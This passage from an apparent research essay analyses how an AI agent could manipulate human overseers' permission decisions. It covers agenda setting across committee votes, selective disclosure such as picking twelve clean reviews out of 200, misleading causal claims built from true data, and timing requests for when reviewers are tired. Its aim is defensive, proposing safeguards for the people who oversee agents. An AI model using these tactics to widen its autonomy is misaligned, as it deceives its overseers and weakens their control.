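Showing all four packages at once would help the committee less than it helps a single overseer. The overseers could rule out z, since all of them prefer 0. But one majority prefers a to 0, another prefers b to a, and a third prefers 0 to b, so comparing all the packages together gives the committee no definite answer.

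### How far a sequence of votes can go

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles like this can lead to almost any policy, and Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978. The McKelvey–Schofield theorem treats each possible policy as a point in a space with at least two dimensions. For an AI agent, the dimensions might be the hours a day it may work unsupervised and the amount of money it may spend. In McKelvey's version, each voter has a favourite point and prefers points closer to it. The voters choose by majority between the current policy and a new one, each voting for the one they prefer without considering later votes.

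Usually, every policy would lose a majority vote to some alternative. In that case, the theorem shows that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including policies that all the voters dislike. Schofield's version allows more general preferences, as long as they change smoothly from one policy to the next.

The reason is easiest to see with three voters whose favourite points form a triangle. A circle centred on each voter's favourite point and passing through the current policy contains every policy that voter would prefer to the current one. Where two circles overlap, two of the three voters prefer the new policy, and there is nearly always some overlap. Whoever proposes the policies can pick a point in the overlap, draw new circles through it, and repeat the process.

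The theorem applies less neatly to permissions because many of them are either on or off, though spending limits and working hours come in degrees. An agent that needs a good reason for every request also can't propose whatever point it likes.

More importantly, the theorem does not apply when the voters disagree along only one dimension. If overseers differ only about how much autonomy is right, and each likes a level less the further it is from their own favourite, then the middle overseer's favourite level beats every other in a majority vote. A committee is therefore fairly safe if its members differ only in how cautious or permissive they are, but less safe if they also disagree about which kinds of permission are dangerous.

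### Whether looking ahead protects a committee

McKelvey assumes that voters never look ahead, which is probably unrealistic for three experienced managers. Suppose the overseers know that the agent will propose a, then b, then z, whatever happens. They can then work backward from the last vote. If they accept b, z will win the next vote. If they refuse b and stay at a, z will lose, because the operations and product leads prefer a to z. So they accept a, refuse b, and stay at a.

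The agent can do a little better with another fixed order. In 1984, the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that when voters look ahead, a fixed sequence of proposals can reach only policies within two majority steps of the start. Package b is two steps from 0, and the agent gets it by proposing b first and a second. Most of the committee prefers 0 to b, but the overseers know that if they refuse b, they will end up with a. The product and security leads prefer b to a, so they vote for b.

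This limit depends on the voting procedure. Political scientists call the choice and order of proposals an agenda. Earlier work mainly studied agendas in which voters choose between each new proposal and the winner of the previous vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that real legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other types. Allowing these types gives whoever sets the agenda more influence, even over voters who think strategically.

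Ali and colleagues found a more serious problem when they let the proposer choose each proposal after seeing the last vote, rather than requiring it to fix the sequence in advance. An AI agent that asks for permissions as it works can also choose each request after seeing the response to the last one.

Suppose everyone knows there will be three rounds of voting. In the last round, the agent will propose the widest package that can win, which is a if it has nothing, b if it has a, and z if it has b. The overseers can foresee this in the second round. If the agent still has nothing, refusing a would only delay it until the last round, while accepting it would lead to b. A majority prefers b to a, so they accept. If the agent already has a, refusing b would only delay it, while accepting it would lead to z. The operations and security leads prefer z to b, so they vote for b. In the first round,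 then, refusing a would lead to b, and accepting it would lead to z. The same two leads therefore vote for a, and the agent gets z.

The security lead, who thinks the agent should have no autonomy at all, votes yes in every round. The committee can't credibly commit to refusing *a* in the last round, so each overseer votes for the less bad of two outcomes that both seem unavoidable.

Ali and colleagues prove that a proposer with enough rounds gets its favourite package wherever the process starts, provided a condition they call manipulability holds. The condition is that for every package except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. If the number of packages is finite, the proposer never needs more rounds than that number minus one. If the condition fails, the proposer can't get its favourite from some starting points.

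When policies are points in space and each voter prefers policies closer to their own favourite, the condition almost always holds in three or more dimensions, even if the voters want nearly the same thing. In two dimensions, it fails if the proposer's favourite lies outside the area spanned by the voters' favourites, as it would for an agent that wants more autonomy of both kinds than any overseer does. Such an agent could gain by adding a third issue, even one on which it already has everything it wants.

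A stricter voting rule doesn't necessarily help. Ali and colleagues also study problems in which benefits can be moved between members, for example through side payments. When approval in these problems requires q votes out of n, the proposer gets its favourite outcome within n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. This means within three rounds under a two-thirds rule, and within ten if nine votes out of ten are required. The result doesn't apply if any member has a veto.

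These results are strong, but they hold only if the voting ends at a known point. Ali and colleagues compare their model with earlier ones in which the committee can always be asked to reconsider. If that were possible in the example, the agent would get only a. The overseers would refuse to go from a to b because they would expect b to lead to z, and a majority prefers a to z. Permission requests in a company usually have no last round, which helps the overseers, but a launch date or the end of a contract might create one.

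Also, in the model, only the agent can make proposals. Most companies don't work this way, and the rest could easily avoid it. If any overseer can call a vote to return to an earlier package, the security lead can propose going from z back to 0 and win unanimously.

### Evidence from real committees

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied the question partly because they faced it themselves. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Earlier discussions had narrowed the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

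From the research that followed, they concluded that in some circumstances one can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, though they didn't yet know how wide this range of circumstances was. The case resembles the worry about AI agents in one respect, because the people who influenced the decision were insiders who had a stake in the result and did not need to lie. But the club was choosing one fleet from a known set of options by eliminating the others, whereas an agent's permissions accumulate over months.

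In the early laboratory work, committee members had little chance to talk to each other, and several theories suggested that the agenda would matter less if they could. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, designed an experiment that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the group's choice. This suggests that overseers can't rely on discussion among themselves to cancel out the agenda's influence.

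These experiments concerned options that compete with each other. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) studied independent proposals, any number of which could pass. Their 225 participants voted in committees of three. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and took 2 from each of the others. Purely selfish members should vote down all three proposals in any order, because each proposal hurts two of the three members. In some sessions a member acting as chair chose the order, and in others a computer chose it at random. The participants played twelve times with changing partners.

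The order mattered anyway, because people return favours. Members voted for early proposals that lost them points, hoping that others would support theirs later, which made early proposals more likely to pass. Chairs who used the order to their own advantage generally gained from it, especially when everyone could see who had voted for what. Members whom the order put at a disadvantage supported the chair's proposal less often, but the drop was too small to deter the chairs.

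Teams in a company could make similar trades if each wants the agent to have a different permission. The operations lead might back the product lead's request in April and expect support in return in May. In the experiment, these trades left each member 2 points ahead, because they gained 6 points from their own proposal and lost 2 on each of the other two. If each proposal had cost the others 4 points instead, passing all three would have left every member 2 points worse off, even if the trades had looked fair to everyone involved.

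Outside the laboratory, the large and arbitrary policy shifts that McKelvey's theorem allows seem to be rare, as Sauermann (2021) notes in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*. The leading explanation based on voters' preferences is that voters think strategically about where each vote will lead, but Sauermann considers this incomplete because of what it assumes about people's motives. Theorems about what a sequence of votes could do are poor evidence of what usually happens, but better evidence that a committee shouldn't rely on majority voting alone to keep its decisions from drifting.

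### Decisions that constrain each other

Order can also matter because earlier decisions limit later ones. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) models a person or group considering a series of statements one at a time. For each statement, they have an initial disposition, which is the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. If the statements they have already accepted logically settle the new one, they follow the logic, even against their initial disposition. Otherwise they follow the disposition. List calls this giving priority to the past and compares it to the way courts follow precedent.

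Suppose an engineer at the billing company finds each of these statements convincing:

- A person must approve every change to the live system.
- The agent may undo a failed release at night without waking anyone.
- If a person must approve every change to the live system, the agent may not undo a release without waking anyone.

They can't all be true. If the engineer starts with the rule about approval and then accepts the link between the statements, they have to refuse the request to undo releases at night. If they start by granting that request and then accept the link, they have to give up the rule. The engineer has the same dispositions and makes no logical mistakes in either case, but the order determines whether they keep the rule or the exception.

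List proves that two orders can lead to contradictory verdicts on some statement if and only if the decider's initial dispositions are inconsistent, meaning that the statements they are disposed to accept can't all be true together. If the dispositions are consistent, there may still be a milder effect, where one order leads the decider to accept a statement that another order leaves undecided. This happens if and only if the dispositions violate deductive closure, which requires the decider to accept whatever follows from the other things they accept.

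For example, an engineer may accept that the agent can deploy anything that passes the tests and that changes to the manual always pass them. It follows that the agent can deploy changes to the manual. An engineer who has never put these two facts together might hesitate if asked about the manual first, but would have to say yes if asked after accepting both.

An engineer whose dispositions are consistent and deductively closed will reach the same conclusions in any order. List treats how many people meet that standard as an empirical question. Gold and List (2004) use the same model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would certainly save 200 over a gamble.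 When they mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble, though the programmes were the same. Gold and List suggest that different descriptions lead people to consider different things first, and that this changes the decision only if their dispositions contain a hidden inconsistency. If they are right, ordinary people have dispositions that a well-chosen order could exploit.

Consistency is harder for committees, because a committee can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. List gives the example of a three-member government considering higher spending on education, health and defence. Each member supports a different pair of increases, so each increase has a majority. All the members oppose higher taxes, and they agree that the government can pay for any two of the increases without raising taxes, but not for all three.

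If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a rise, approves the first two spending increases it considers, and then has to refuse the last. If it votes on taxes at the end, it approves all three increases and has to accept a tax rise that every member opposes. Similarly, an AI oversight committee that sets a ceiling on total risk first may have to turn down the last permission, while one that leaves the ceiling until the end may have to raise it, although no member wanted to.

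List shows that no voting method can treat all members equally, work for every combination of consistent individual views, always reach a verdict on every question, and never depend on the order of the questions. Under any method that meets the first three conditions, some combination of views will make the outcome depend on the order, though not every committee will have this problem.

Each solution gives up one of those requirements. A committee can let one member decide everything, or it can require unanimity, which removes the order effect but leaves many questions undecided. It can also require a large enough supermajority, which prevents contradictory outcomes but not the milder effect. With five separate questions, more than four-fifths of the members would have to agree.

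The most attractive solution is a pattern of opinion that a committee may already have. Its members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end and all those who say no are at the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its views are consistent because that person's are. A committee whose members differ only in how cautious they are would fit this pattern.

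### Why a coherent overseer can still go wrong

List's result is compatible with the example of permissions A and B, where a single overseer with consistent values gets different results from different orders, because the record of each approval omits the comparison behind it. When the engineers granted A, they correctly judged that having A was better than having nothing, and that is still true. But the settings file records only that the agent may use A. Once the agent also has B, the relevant question is whether A and B together are better than B alone, and nobody has asked it.

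In List's terms, the engineers would accept each of three statements when considering it in isolation: the agent should have A, it should have B, and if it has B it shouldn't have A. The statements are inconsistent, even though the values behind them are consistent. The inconsistency comes from treating "better than nothing" as if it meant "should have". Engineers who asked which permissions belong in the best set would reach the same answer whatever order the requests came in.

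An agent can't use the order of its requests to keep more autonomy than a single coherent overseer would approve, as long as the overseer reconsiders old permissions along with new ones and can easily withdraw them. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the agent was planning anything for this to work.

A committee needs a further safeguard, because reopening old grants may only restart the cycle. The three overseers could vote to go from *z* back to 0, and the agent could then ask for *a* again. One solution is to require unanimous approval for any wider package but let a majority return to an earlier one. Each overseer would then be better off after every grant, so the summation objection would apply to each of them separately, and no series of grants could leave any of them worse off than at the start. The drawback is that one overseer can block a useful permission. In the example,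 the security lead would veto *a*, even though the other two overseers want the agent to deploy to staging.

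## Choosing which true cases to raise

Reviewing old grants and comparing combinations will protect the engineers only if they estimate V correctly. They rely on the agent for much of the information behind that estimate, so the agent can distort it by choosing which facts to disclose.

### Twelve clean reviews

Suppose the billing agent asks to merge small code changes without human review. The company has logged 200 reviews of such changes. The reviewer changed nothing in 190 of them and caught a serious error in the other 10. In its request, the agent describes 12 reviews, all from the 190, and points out that each took an engineer half an hour and made no difference.

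An engineer who checks the twelve will find every description accurate. The clean record won't look suspicious either. If the engineer had drawn 12 reviews from the log at random, the chance that all of them were clean would be

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (179/189) ≈ 0.53

So more than half of all fair samples would look just like the agent's, and nothing in the cases themselves shows that the agent picked them.

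If a random dozen reviews are all clean, that is useful evidence that reviewers rarely catch serious errors. A random dozen would be clean only about 6% of the time if reviewers had caught serious errors in 40 of the 200 reviews, and roughly eight times as often if they had caught them in 10. But an agent that looks for clean reviews will find twelve in either case. Its dozen shows only that the log contains at least 12 clean reviews, which is almost no evidence of how often review catches errors.

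The omitted fact could easily change the decision. At half an hour each, the 200 reviews took 100 hours, or 10 hours for each serious error caught, and a company might gladly spend that time to protect its billing system. The agent's cases would lead the company to think it had spent six hours on reviews with no benefit.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) finds a similar danger in lawsuits. Hard evidence may mislead a court when the party presenting it has private information that is strong relative to the evidence's face value. The agent is in this position because it has read all 200 entries and offers twelve that would be weak evidence even if it had drawn them at random.

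### Why silence should count against the agent

The main reply from economics is that sensible engineers wouldn't be misled by this, because they would wonder why the agent left out the total. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it may reveal it even when it is bad. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the argument and later research.

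Suppose the number of serious errors in the log is 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the engineers consider each equally likely. The agent knows the number and can prove it by sharing the log, which takes no effort. The engineers know this. They also know that the agent wants them to believe the number is low, because the lower they think it is, the more kinds of change they will let the agent merge alone.

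1. If the agent never disclosed the number, the engineers would assume the average, which is 10. An agent whose number is 0 or 5 would do better to show it.
2. The engineers can work this out, so they take silence to mean 10, 15 or 20, with an average of 15. Now an agent whose number is 10 would do better to show it.
3. Silence then means 15 or 20, with an average of 17.5, so an agent whose number is 15 shows it too.
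4. Only 20 is left, and the engineers treat an agent that says nothing as if its number were 20.

Economists call this unraveling. It happens even if the agent isn't candid, as long as the engineers assume the worst about anything the agent could have shown them and didn't. Engineers who reason this way would take twelve clean reviews with no total as a sign that the total is bad.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result. For example, quality has to lie on a single scale, the seller has to know it fully, and disclosure has to be free. Buyers must know what range of quality is possible and draw rational conclusions about a seller who stays silent. Dranove and Jin find that unraveling often doesn't happen in practice. Restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulators made them publish, and patients may keep believing their hospital is above average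 when it discloses nothing.

### When the agent can stay quiet

Unraveling may not protect even perfectly rational engineers. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that it fails when the receiver isn't sure whether the sender has any information, as Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) recount in *Communicating with Anecdotes*.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody has counted the errors in the log, so that the agent has no number to show. An agent that has counted and found 15 or 20 can now pass for one that hasn't. When the engineers hear nothing, they expect

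(0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 20) / 0.7 ≈ 12.1

errors. An agent whose number is 10 or less still shows it, but one with 15 or 20 does better by keeping quiet. The engineers know the odds and the agent's motives, and they make no mistake in their reasoning. They just can't tell ignorance from concealment.

Unraveling can also fail when the decision is yes or no, as it is for most permission requests. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who may be vague but must not say anything false, and a receiver who knows the sender's aims and updates beliefs correctly. Suppose the engineers will approve the request if they expect at most 12 errors. If they hear nothing, they expect 10, so they approve. An agent with a low error count gains nothing by disclosing it, and an agent with 15 or 20 errors can get approval by staying silent, though the engineers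 would have refused had they known the number.

This is one possible equilibrium, a pattern in which neither side would gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. Titova and Zhang show that there is always another, in which the sender reveals everything because the receiver is suspicious of vagueness. The engineers could steer the agent toward this second equilibrium by announcing that they will refuse any request that doesn't state the total.

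An agent may also create the evidence it selects from. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026), Arieli and Stewart consider a receiver who doesn't know how many tests the sender was able to run. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver wants it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The sender runs the same test as often as it can and shows only the best result.

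If a good product always passes a test and a bad one passes 20% of the time, their formulas imply that a pass from a single test would make the receiver 83% confident in the product. If the sender can run two tests on average, a pass justifies only 75% confidence, because the sender may have repeated the test. That is just enough for the receiver to accept the product. The receiver then accepts a bad product a third of the time and, on average, gains nothing from the testing. An agent that can repeat a trial deployment until one goes well is in much the same position as this sender, unless software outside its control records every attempt.

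### What a careful receiver still loses

Sometimes the agent can't show everything, because an engineer will read only a short request. Milgrom's 1981 paper includes a seller who can reveal only a fixed number of data points and always chooses the most favourable ones. Haghtalab and colleagues study the extreme case, where the sender passes on one true item, which they call an anecdote.

In the model, the truth is a number θ. The sender has n anecdotes, each equal to θ plus random noise, and can't alter them. The sender wants the receiver's action to equal θ + M_S, and the receiver wants it to equal θ + M_R, where M_S and M_R differ. The receiver starts with no idea what θ is, but knows n, how the noise is distributed, and both preferences, and applies probability theory correctly.

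Let β be the average amount by which the sender's chosen anecdote exceeds the truth, θ. A receiver who hears an anecdote x subtracts β, adds their own preferred shift M_R, and takes the action x − β + M_R. Subtracting β removes the slant, so the sender doesn't mislead the receiver on average. But x − β still differs from θ by a random amount, and the receiver's expected loss equals the variance of the anecdote.

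The sender keeps choosing slanted anecdotes even though the receiver knows it, because a receiver who expects a slant would overcorrect if given a representative anecdote. If the sender could commit in advance to a rule for choosing anecdotes, it would pick the rule that gives the receiver the most precise information, and both would be better off.

The loss of precision can be large. Haghtalab and colleagues calculate this for a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. With its scale set to 1, a randomly chosen anecdote has a variance of 2. A sender who knows the truth, shares the receiver's preferences and has 20 anecdotes can send one with an average squared error of only 0.005. A sender with very different preferences sends its most extreme anecdote, and the variance is about 1.64 even when the sender has a huge number to choose from. The receiver would learn more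 from a like-minded sender with two anecdotes, whose average squared error is 0.5.

But selection is sometimes less harmful. When the noise follows a normal distribution, the most extreme anecdote becomes more precise as n grows, so a sender with enough information is worth listening to regardless of its goals. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) also finds that the best results from a larger pool can be more or less informative than the same number of results picked at random, depending on how the data are distributed.

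The review log is close to the worst case. If the agent showed engineers the best of 200 test scores and they knew how it was chosen, they could estimate the average, because the best score tends to rise and fall with the others. But all clean reviews are equally clean, and almost every log contains twelve of them, so the engineers can't use twelve clean reviews to estimate how the other reviews went.

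The correction also requires engineers to know how strong the slant is. If they underestimate it, they will be wrong by the difference, in the agent's favour. Laboratory evidence on how well people correct for slant is mixed. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

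Two other experiments found weaknesses in how receivers responded. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything left out, but the receivers didn't become more suspicious. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing a researcher selected samples much as theory predicts, while those playing the evaluator departed significantly from its predictions. Those playing the researcher always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

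### Causal claims

A request to relax a safeguard often rests on a causal claim, such as the claim that slow reviews lead to outages. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) find that true data can support a false causal claim, and that introducing such a claim is often much easier than removing it.

Suppose that weeks with slow reviews at the billing company also have more outages, though neither causes the other. Large changes take longer to review and are more likely to break something, and staff shortages both slow reviews and lead to outages. The agent mentions neither of these causes and instead brings up customer traffic. Heavy traffic causes outages but has no overall connection with the speed of reviews. Among weeks with an outage, however, those with light traffic tend to have slower reviews, because the outage is more likely to have come from a large change or a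 staff shortage.

This extra fact seems to settle which way the causation runs. If outages slowed reviews, heavy traffic would be correlated with slow reviews, but it isn't. The only causal pattern among the three that fits the data is that slow reviews and heavy traffic both cause outages. The engineers have reached a false conclusion from only true data. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's own example, which has the same structure, a business school brings up work experience to persuade an employee that its degree raises earnings, when ability and social skills actually explain both the degree and the earnings.

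A colleague who wants to correct the engineers has a harder job. If the colleague points out only that large changes cause both problems, staff shortages will still make slow reviews and outages occur together in weeks with changes of similar size. The apparent link disappears only once the colleague has revealed every common cause. Revealing one or two well-chosen variables can establish a causal link, if suitable ones exist, but there is no limit to how many may be needed to dispel a false one.

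The result depends on how the receiver reasons. Burkovskaya and Starkov's naïve receiver accepts any causal story that fits the disclosed data, while their sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative. Both know the exact statistical relationships among the variables they have seen, but neither considers causes that nobody has mentioned. An engineer who says "something else could be causing both" is therefore more careful than the sophisticated receiver and would not have to accept the agent's claim.

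If outages really did slow down reviews, the sender could not convince a sophisticated receiver that slow reviews cause outages, no matter which true variables it selected.

The order in which people hear explanations matters, because a receiver who has accepted a causal story gives it up only when new data contradict it. If somebody mentions large changes and staff shortages before the agent makes its case, the argument about traffic no longer works. The engineers could protect themselves by writing down what they think causes outages before they read a request that depends on the cause.

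### Whether selective truth is dishonest

People judge selective truth differently depending on the speaker's role. A lawyer in court may present only one side, and a lawyer working for a cause may even choose which test cases to bring, because the judge expects this and the other side has a lawyer too. A financial adviser who showed a client only a fund's good years would betray the client, who hired the adviser to look at every year.

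An employee may be in either position. An employee who asks for a raise can reasonably list successes and leave the manager to remember the failures. But if the manager asks the same employee whether code review is worth the time, the manager expects to hear the evidence for and against it. The agent's request asks for something the agent may want, but it also reports on a log that the engineers haven't read. They are relying on the agent's account of the log, so the adviser's standard seems right for that report.

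AI developers' published standards broadly agree. Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis is one example, and another is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Its February 2025 version treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. The ten caught errors are clearly information of that kind. These documents set out what the developers want, and only experiments can show how closely the models comply.

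Neither standard gives much guidance on a whole series of requests. One proposal is that a series is manipulative if it would fail once the overseers knew the plan behind it. This test works well for the twelve reviews, because the request would fail if the agent added that it had picked them from the 190 that changed nothing. It also works for an agent that asks for a narrow permission before a broad one so as to keep both, because engineers who knew this would compare the two.

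But an innocent agent can fail the test. Suppose it plans to ask for low-risk permissions first so that the engineers can see how it performs. A nervous engineer might refuse everything on learning that the agent had a plan at all, even though the plan hid nothing relevant. A guilty agent can also pass, because overseers who don't understand how much selection matters might hear about the plan and still say yes, much as the receivers in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* failed to become more suspicious.

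A better test is whether overseers would change their decision if they knew the plan, had seen what it left out, and understood how the selection worked. The sender in the anecdote model would pass even this test, because the receiver already knows the strategy and corrects for it. That seems right, since the sender deceives nobody, though it could be more helpful.

### Letting the overseers choose the cases

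The simplest remedy is for the engineers to pick the reviews themselves, at random. The agent then can't influence which ones they see, and they don't need to know its motives. A random sample of twelve is too small, however, because it would miss all ten caught errors 53% of the time. The engineers would need to draw 51 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Sampling is more likely to miss rare disasters. If only one of the 200 reviews had prevented a catastrophe, a sample of 51 would include it about a quarter of the time. When the log records outcomes, as this one does, it is better to count them all and use the sample to check that the records are accurate.

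Sampling covers only what the log contains. Some of the 190 clean reviews may have been clean because the agent, or whoever wrote the change, took more care knowing that a person would check it. A sample of past reviews can't show how many errors would appear once the reviews stopped. It also can't reveal a request the agent never made, such as the one for a copy of the live logs without customers' names.

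### Requiring the contrary cases

The company could also require every request to include the strongest evidence against it, the total number of relevant cases, and an explanation of how the agent chose its examples. This would restore the conditions for unraveling, because the engineers would know that the agent had a total and could treat its omission as bad news.

A duty to disclose can discourage people from finding things out. Dranove and Jin describe research by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) showing that mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to collect less information when it is costly to acquire. A drug company that has to publish every finding about side effects might run fewer studies of them. Similarly, an agent that must report any count it makes has a reason not to count. The company using the agent can avoid this by having separate software keep the records.

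Requiring the agent to disclose its interest in the outcome would be a weaker safeguard. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), cited by Dranove and Jin, argue that people don't discount advice enough when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, and that the adviser may feel freer to exaggerate.

If the agent never lies, the engineers can learn a lot by asking it direct questions. For example, they could ask how many of the 200 reviews caught a serious error. The agent could answer truthfully with a single number, so a refusal would be revealing. But the engineers have to know what to ask. They could add a general question, such as whether the agent knows of anything that might lead them to refuse the request, but then they would be relying on its judgement about what they would consider important.

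### An opposing advocate

A second system could be assigned to argue against each request. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and the economist John Roberts showed that competition between informed parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right decision. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, then whenever the decision-maker is about to make a wrong decision, one party can reveal the missing facts and has a reason to. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges which gave the more useful true information.

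In the review example, an opponent with access to the log would point to the ten caught errors. If the argument stopped there, the engineers would have seen 22 cases, and review caught something serious in 10 of them. They might think that review catches errors almost half the time, when the true rate is 5%. The agent would then want to reveal the total number of cases, since it helps its argument, so the engineers should let the exchange continue until neither side has anything to add.

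This depends on the two sides being opposed and having the same access to evidence. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, and the model is biased toward wider autonomy, it may not search hard for reasons to refuse. Opposition also doesn't remove the asymmetry that Burkovskaya and Starkov found, because the opponent may need to identify many common causes to undo one misleading causal claim.

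Letting each side accuse the other of withholding evidence could make decisions worse. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. Without suitable safeguards, the court's decisions get worse when one party can test the other to persuade the court that the other withheld something relevant. For permission requests, engineers who can open the log would do better to check the disputed fact themselves than to judge which side seems to be hiding more.

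## Choosing when to ask

An agent that controls when it asks for permission could win approval for an honest request that would be refused at another time. It could ask when the engineer who reviews the request is tired, or after the engineer has agreed to something similar, which may make them more willing to agree again. It could also ask when the evidence looks better than it did before or will later.

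Coding agents already have a good deal of this control. Claude Code, for example, decides when most of its pauses happen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons it stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. In 12% of cases it stopped to ask for missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic regards the pauses as a useful kind of oversight, and the figures give no evidence that Claude was picking favourable moments.

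### How closely people read

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people read permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

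The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed, and both missed the other 110. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would therefore have raised the catch rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. If these figures held for a real agent, waiting until late in a session would raise its chance of getting a dangerous command approved from about 83% to 95%. Timing would matter, but the 83% approval rate early in a session is a much bigger problem. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different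 people, and those with the longest sessions may have been less careful from the start.

According to Anthropic, people in ordinary use approve 97% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate isn't alarming by itself, since most prompts are probably harmless. The rejected plans show that users do object to some things. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without considering safety, and rejecting a plan is easy before the work has begun.

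Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers were working on code they had no reason to care about. An engineer responsible for a live billing system would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic's data from real use show a smaller gap. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have been doing different kinds of work.

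Independent research also finds that attention slips. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. The January request in the billing case was to run a test suite that the engineers had already approved every time for three weeks. People stop reading requests like this because they are neither risky nor unexpected.

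But fatigue can't be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of these seven. In another group, an automated reviewer allowed eight routine actions and left participants with ten decisions, including all seven overreaching actions. They approved 46% of the seven, so having fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. Some of them may have approved the lounge pass because they thought it was a good idea.

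Approval habits also change over months. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures are the evidence for the shift described earlier, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But people who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more to begin with.

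Interrupting the agent works well when a user can see an action going wrong. It works less well for a standing grant, because the permission stays in the settings file after the agent stops. If the billing company considers standing grants at a monthly meeting, fatigue from ordinary prompts hardly matters. But Codex can suggest a standing rule inside an ordinary approval prompt, so an engineer might accept it with no more thought than they give to a single command. The company could prevent this by handling standing grants separately from those prompts.

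### After an earlier yes

Psychologists use the term "foot-in-the-door effect" for the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one later. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the effect in 1966. In their first experiment, with 156 women in Palo Alto, California, they telephoned some of the women to ask a few questions about household soap. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could visit for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

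In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% agreed if somebody had asked them two weeks earlier to display a small sign on the same subject. This famous result comes from quite a small study. The final analysis covered 105 women and 7 men, according to Macmillan Learning's close reading of the paper.

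Later studies usually found much smaller effects. Meta-analyses from the 1980s, which combined many experiments, found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If about half of all people agree overall, a correlation of 0.15 means that those who received the small request first agreed around 15 percentage points more often than those who didn't. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, no later study has matched the size of the original effect. The paper reports repeats of the original experiment in Ukraine and Poland. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

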